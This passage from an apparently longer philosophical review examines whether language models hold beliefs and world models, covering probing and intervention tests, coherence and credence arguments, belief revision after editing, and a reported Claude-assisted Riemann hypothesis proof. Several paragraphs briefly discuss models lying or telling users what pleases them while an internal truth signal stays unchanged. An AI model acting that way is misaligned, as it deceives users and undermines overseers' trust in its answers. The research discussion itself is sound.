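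Herrmann and Levinstein illustrate a test for use with an imagined model that advises someone going out in the rain to take an umbrella, not a newspaper or an apple. If researchers push the activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false" and the model then recommends the newspaper, it was probably relying on that representation. This is a harder test than asking the model whether the sentence is true, because the belief has to affect a decision. The result is also harder to interpret than an edit to Othello-GPT's board, where the rules determine which moves should change. The effect of a belief depends on what the model is trying to do, since true beliefs are as useful for lying as for giving honest advice.

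Errors can also provide evidence, because a representation must be able to be wrong. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes how to test this with grammar. Suppose a model writes a plural verb after a singular subject. If a probe shows that the network encoded the subject as plural, and changing that encoding to singular corrects the verb, then a false representation probably caused the mistake. Researchers could test factual errors the same way, by checking whether the truth signal was also wrong and whether correcting it corrects the answer.

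All four criteria apply to a model at a single moment. Herrmann and Levinstein discuss stability over time but do not require it, partly because philosophers disagree about which rules govern changes of belief. They suggest only that it may be reasonable to expect some beliefs to stay fixed within a conversation. Gemma 3's truth signal reversed during a debate about its own consciousness. Such a signal could in principle meet all four criteria before and after the reversal, so evidence of a stable internal model has to include repeated measurements as the context changes.

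### A formal definition of a world model

Li and colleagues define a world model with a diagram that has two routes from the world to a simplified picture of it. For the vacuum cleaner, one route runs through the network. A camera turns the room into an image, the first layers turn the image into activations, and a simple function reads the robot's position on a floor plan from those activations. The other route skips the network: someone who can see the room marks the robot's position on the plan. The network contains a world model if both routes lead to the same point:

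φ(world) = g(f₁(α(world)))

Here α is the camera, f₁ is the first part of the network, g reads the activations, and φ simplifies the room directly into a plan. In practice, a close match is enough.

Both φ and g have to be simple. In most experiments g is linear, and φ is something a person can easily understand. Otherwise the definition would be empty, because researchers could choose any g and call its output a model of the world.

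Their example from language is a network that other researchers had trained to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. One of its neurons tracked whether the reviewer was pleased or displeased. The world here is the reviewers and their feelings, the simplified picture is a single scale from negative to positive, and g just reads the value of that neuron.

Some cases that fit the definition are trivial, so Li and colleagues add three conditions:

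- A world model is *learned* if no equally simple function can read it directly from the network's input.
- It is *emergent* if no equally simple function can read it from the output. (The word has nothing to do with abilities that appear suddenly in training.) Finding sentiment inside a network whose job is to report sentiment would be no surprise.
- It is *causal* if changing it changes some aspect of the output in the expected way. When the researchers fixed the sentiment neuron at zero, the network wrote negative reviews, and when they fixed it at one, it wrote positive ones.

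The conditions matter because the basic definition does not exclude the lookup table for noughts and crosses, which predicts every board without a model of the game. Suppose a network implements the table with one unit per stored sequence, and only the matching unit switches on. A linear function can read the position without error, because it can assign any board to any unit. Switching on a different unit changes the output, so the representation is also causal.

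But it isn't emergent, because the output is the board itself. If the table gave legal moves instead, the "learned" condition would exclude it. Marks in noughts and crosses never change, so adding up each player's moves gives the board. Othello is a much better test because its discs change colour, so a simple sum of the moves doesn't give the board.

The same condition casts doubt on a well-known result about geography. Gurnee and Tegmark found that linear probes could read the locations of places from the activations of Llama 2 models. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein 2026) calls this compelling evidence of coherent representations of space. Li and colleagues are more cautious. Simple counts of which words occur together already contain a rough linear map of the world, presumably because texts often mention neighbouring places together. The network may have preserved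 this map without working anything out.

To settle the matter, researchers would need to apply the same kind of probe to the word counts. If the map from the network's activations is much more accurate than the map from the counts, the network must have added something. They would also need to move a city on the internal map and see whether the model's answers about distances and directions change to match.

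Li and colleagues expect general language models to have at most *local* world models, which work only in some contexts. They also allow that a network may combine a world model with rough shortcuts, as Othello-GPT does. Millière and Buckner note that a researcher might make two stricter demands. The world model should be consistent across its whole domain, which the same-state test on taxi routes measured, and the system should be able to run the world model "offline" to work out what would happen if it acted differently. They know of no evidence that Othello-GPT simulates future moves in this way.

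### From incoherence to the absence of beliefs

Contradictory answers invite a simple argument:

1. A system has beliefs only if they largely fit together.
2. A language model's answers often contradict each other.
3. Therefore, language models do not have beliefs.

The first premise has a long history in philosophy. Herrmann and Levinstein cite Donald Davidson, who held that a "belief" that doesn't fit with a person's other beliefs isn't a belief. But the premise requires only that beliefs largely cohere, and people fall short of perfect coherence too. In experiments that Millière and Buckner describe, people accept invalid arguments more readily when the conclusion is believable, and they do better on a logic puzzle about under-age drinkers than on the same puzzle about letters and numbers. We don't conclude from these biases that people have no beliefs, and language models show similar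 biases.

The comparison does not show that language models are as coherent as people. *LLMs Don't Have a Coherent Model of the World*, a forum post with examples from GPT-3.5, argues that people, unlike language models, know when they are guessing and make mistakes about the world that are usually coherent. In a reply to a reader, the author grants that language models contain many implicit models of the world but calls them "a bunch of fragments".

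The evidence in the post is anecdotal and old, and the author admits that people also switch between models of the world. A biologist thinking about a hormone's effects doesn't calculate the chemistry, and someone facing a challenge may adopt an encouraging view of their chances instead of an accurate one. Perhaps the more important difference is how people and language models respond when two of their partial models conflict. A fair comparison would show people and language models their own conflicting answers, then record how often they noticed the conflict and which answer they gave up.

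No threshold separates enough coherence from too little. Herrmann and Levinstein say only that the more coherent a representation is, the more useful it is to treat it as a belief. This suggests a practical test. Researchers could predict a model's answers to new, related questions in two ways, by attributing a belief to the model and by using a record of its past answers to similar wording. If attributing the belief gives better predictions, the model is coherent enough on that subject. Researchers could test each subject separately, since a model might pass on European capitals but fail on its own consciousness.

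The second premise also gives only weak support to the conclusion, because a wrong answer may be a failure of performance. Psychologists distinguish competence, what a system is able to do, from performance, what it does on a given occasion. Millière and Buckner warn that a model may succeed by using a shortcut that fails when the task changes slightly, or may fail for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. When a prompt contains "not", the outputs of many models shift in the right direction but too weakly to change the answer, which looks like a failure of performance. If a model still contradicted itself when given clear wording, time to reason and a reminder of its earlier answer, that would be much better evidence of conflicting knowledge.

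Goldstein and Levinstein regard instability across prompts as potentially the most serious threat to the idea that language models have beliefs and desires. One of their two possible replies is that every conversation creates a separate agent, so an instance playing chess and an instance writing poetry each have their own beliefs and goals. This may allow each instance to have beliefs, but it gives up on a stable internal model across conversations. It also does not help when answers conflict within a single conversation.

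The other reply is that the model's answers vary because it has a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and sometimes says what it does not believe. If so, its internal signal for truth should stay the same while its answers change. This roughly happened when Llama 3.3 70B played historical characters after light training, but the reversals in Gemma 3 contradicted this prediction. Researchers therefore need to check the prediction in each case, because otherwise anyone could explain away any contradiction as a lie.

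### From the training objective to the absence of beliefs

Another argument does not depend on test results at all. Herrmann and Levinstein quote Murray Shanahan, who in 2022 denied that a bare language model has any real knowledge, on the grounds that its only basic activity is "sequence prediction". Spelled out, the reasoning is:

1. Training rewards a language model only for predicting the next token.
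2. A system trained only to predict tokens does nothing more than predict tokens.
3. Knowing or believing something requires more than that.
4. Therefore, a language model does not know or believe anything.

Levinstein and Herrmann reject the second premise because a system's goal does not determine how the system achieves it. Evolution selects for reproductive success, yet people track the truth about many things because doing so helped their ancestors survive. A network might likewise track the truth because it helps to predict text. Levinstein and Herrmann think experiments must settle whether it does, and they accept that it may not. Millière and Buckner call the mistake in the second premise the "redescription fallacy", and add that the first premise is false of current chatbots, whose later training also rewards them for being helpful and accurate.

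Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a model trained only on text can't learn meaning, because it sees only the form of language, and meaning depends on a connection between that form and the world. They illustrate this with an intelligent octopus that taps a telegraph cable between two islands and learns to imitate one of the islanders from the messages alone. Then the other islander invents a catapult and describes it. The octopus has never seen a catapult, or anything else on land, and Bender and Koller expect its imitation to fail.

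Goldstein and Levinstein reply that a clever enough octopus could form hypotheses about what produces the messages, much as scientists infer things too small to see. There is some evidence that networks can make this kind of inference. Shai and colleagues trained networks only on the visible symbols produced by processes with hidden states, and the networks' activations encoded the probability of each hidden state given the sequence so far. The processes were small and artificial, so the result shows that such inference is possible but doesn't establish that a chatbot has inferred anything about catapults. Many current models are also trained on images, which weakens the premise that they are trained only on text.

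These replies support the claim that language models represent the world, but belief may require more than representation. Goldstein and Levinstein find strong evidence of representation, since a model's activations carry information about the world, affect its output and can have a structure that matches what they represent. They leave open whether models have beliefs, because most theories tie belief to action. Coding agents that plan, test their work and revise the plan strengthen the case for belief, but their goals come from the user's instructions, and many start each session with no memory of the last.

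### When coherence becomes a norm

Hofweber and colleagues develop a more careful version of the argument from training. They grant that a language model may represent the world and ask whether those representations are beliefs. A belief is defective if it is false, but other mental states can be false without being defective. For example, there is nothing wrong with imagining that you are the head chef of a French restaurant when you are not. On this account, a state is a belief because it is supposed to be true.

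A purely pretrained model is supposed to match its training text. If a false but simple picture of the world predicted that text better than a true one, the false picture would serve that purpose better. The text also contradicts itself, so a model that learned it faithfully might have to be incoherent. People are in a different position because the world they learn about contains no contradictions.

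Hofweber and colleagues call pretrained models *arational* because norms of coherence don't apply to them, just as they don't apply to a toaster. In their view, training a model to be truthful makes these norms apply, because truth becomes one of the aims of its internal states. If such a model holds contradictory beliefs, it is *irrational*, as a person would be. They admit that the link to truth is indirect, because human raters can reward only what they themselves believe to be true.

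On this view, the 2019 BERT experiments and the failures of small base models on "not an amphibian" revealed incoherence but not irrationality. To find a failure of rationality, researchers have to look at models with further training. Even there, an inconsistency may mean that the model failed to be coherent or that it accurately learned incoherent text.

To apply norms of probability, Hofweber and colleagues need a measure of how strongly a model believes something. They ask the model "Is it the case that p?" and add up the probabilities of all the ways of agreeing (a) and all the ways of disagreeing (d). The strength of the belief, called the credence, is

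cr(p) = a / (a + d)

If a model gives 30% to answers like "yes", 10% to answers like "no" and 60% to everything else, its credence is 0.3/0.4 = 0.75. Ignoring the other 60% avoids the difficulty in Asher and Bhar's proof, which counted the probability of unrelated strings. The definition doesn't require the credences for p and not-p to add up to 1, so a model can still be incoherent.

Why should they add up to 1? Hofweber and colleagues use an argument from the philosopher James Joyce, which scores credences by their squared distance from the truth. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.6 in both p and not-p. One of the two is true, so the total penalty is

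(1 − 0.6)² + (0 − 0.6)² = 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52

With credences of 0.5 and 0.5, the penalty is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50. This coherent pair has a lower penalty than the incoherent pair whether p is true or false. Joyce proved that for every incoherent set of credences, some coherent set has a lower penalty whichever propositions are true, so a system that aims at the truth has a reason to be coherent.

Hofweber and colleagues say that the measure does not work for a model that can lie, because it relies on the model's answers. Millière and Buckner report a broader objection from Keeling and Street, who see no reliable way to get from the probability of a token to a degree of belief in what a sentence says. Checking the credences against activation probes and the model's choices would help with both problems.

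### How a belief should change

A stable belief should stay the same when irrelevant text is added and change in response to good evidence. Under the standard Bayesian rule, the new probability of a claim h is its old probability given the evidence E: P_new(h) = P_old(h | E).

Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, explain why it is hard to say what a language model should believe after one of its facts is edited. If a model learns that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots, it could conclude that both are American, that both are Canadian or that both come from a third country. The right response also depends on what the model already believes, which researchers seldom know. A system with other work to do also shouldn't spend unlimited effort tracing every consequence of a new fact, so failing to update everything is not always irrational.

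Hase and colleagues used facts from Wikidata to generate an artificial training text of 204 million tokens and trained a language model on it from scratch. Some facts in the text made others more likely, so that a person who had attended a certain school of architecture, for example, was more likely to be an architect. A Bayesian model of the same data provided a clear standard by supplying the correct probabilities after any change. When the researchers edited one fact in the language model, its probabilities for related facts generally did not move to the correct values.

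The model did better before any editing. Hofweber and colleagues report that its probabilities tracked how incoherent the training text was, and they take this as a sign that norms of coherence have some effect. A model could therefore be fairly coherent at one time and still revise its probabilities poorly.

Hase and colleagues suggest this is because pretraining uses a fixed body of text and later training uses fixed judgements from human raters. Neither teaches a model to revise its beliefs when the world changes, so a few more steps of training on a new fact may not trigger any revision process. Hofweber and colleagues go further and argue that norms of revision don't yet apply to language models, because it is unclear what would count as evidence to a model. Editing the weights changes a model without the model drawing a conclusion.

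Goldstein and Levinstein think information in the prompt can change a model's mind, even though the model forgets the change after the conversation, as people often do. The prompt is a better place than training to test how a model revises its beliefs, because the model can weigh a new claim against what it already knows. We can therefore learn little about how well a model weighs evidence from Negation Neglect, which appeared after training but hardly at all in context.

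### From success to a world model

Impressive results support an argument in the opposite direction. On November 20, 2026, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, had found it with the company's model Claude. The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). A 76,000-line version followed on November 25, and the mathematician Michael Rubinstein confirmed it with computer checks in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The argument might run:

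1. Claude played a large part in producing a long, original and correct proof.
2. Memorised answers and shallow pattern matching can't explain this.
3. The best explanation is that Claude has a connected internal model of the mathematics.

Claude's proof avoids the problem that the lookup table raises for other kinds of success, because no table of existing proofs could have contained it. Millière and Buckner discuss a similar machine that Ned Block imagined in 1981, which holds intelligent conversations by finding every reply in a gigantic table. A sceptic could still say that Claude recombined known techniques, but mathematicians do that too.

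A more serious objection is that Lean may have supplied the consistency. A program that got each line right with 99.99% probability, independently of the others, would complete 76,000 lines without a mistake about once in 2,000 attempts. If a checker rejected each bad line and let the program try again, the same program would eventually finish with a perfect proof. Much of that proof's consistency would belong to the program and checker together, as it did to the model and solver when the solver repaired Macaw's answers in *BeliefBank*.

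The objection does not explain the whole achievement. A checker can reject a bad step, but it can't suggest a good one or decide which intermediate result is worth proving. There are far too many possible steps to search by trial and error, and Alpöge provided only part of the guidance needed. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Alpöge's account of guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Claude's share of the work is therefore strong evidence that it has extensive, usable knowledge of how mathematical ideas connect.

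In Li and colleagues' terms, this would be at most a local world model. It would not show that Claude gives consistent answers about history. Millière and Buckner note that models capable of advanced mathematics have failed trick questions about whether a kilogram of metal outweighs a kilogram of feathers. A correct proof also does not reveal what is inside the network, and Li and colleagues require a representation that researchers can find and change.

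Claude's unchecked drafts would be more informative than the finished proof. Researchers could count how often a draft relied on a result in one place and contradicted it in another, or test whether Claude treated two equivalent statements of a theorem as interchangeable. They would have to be careful with its written reasoning, because in experiments cited by Millière and Buckner, models reached correct answers through invalid or even meaningless steps.
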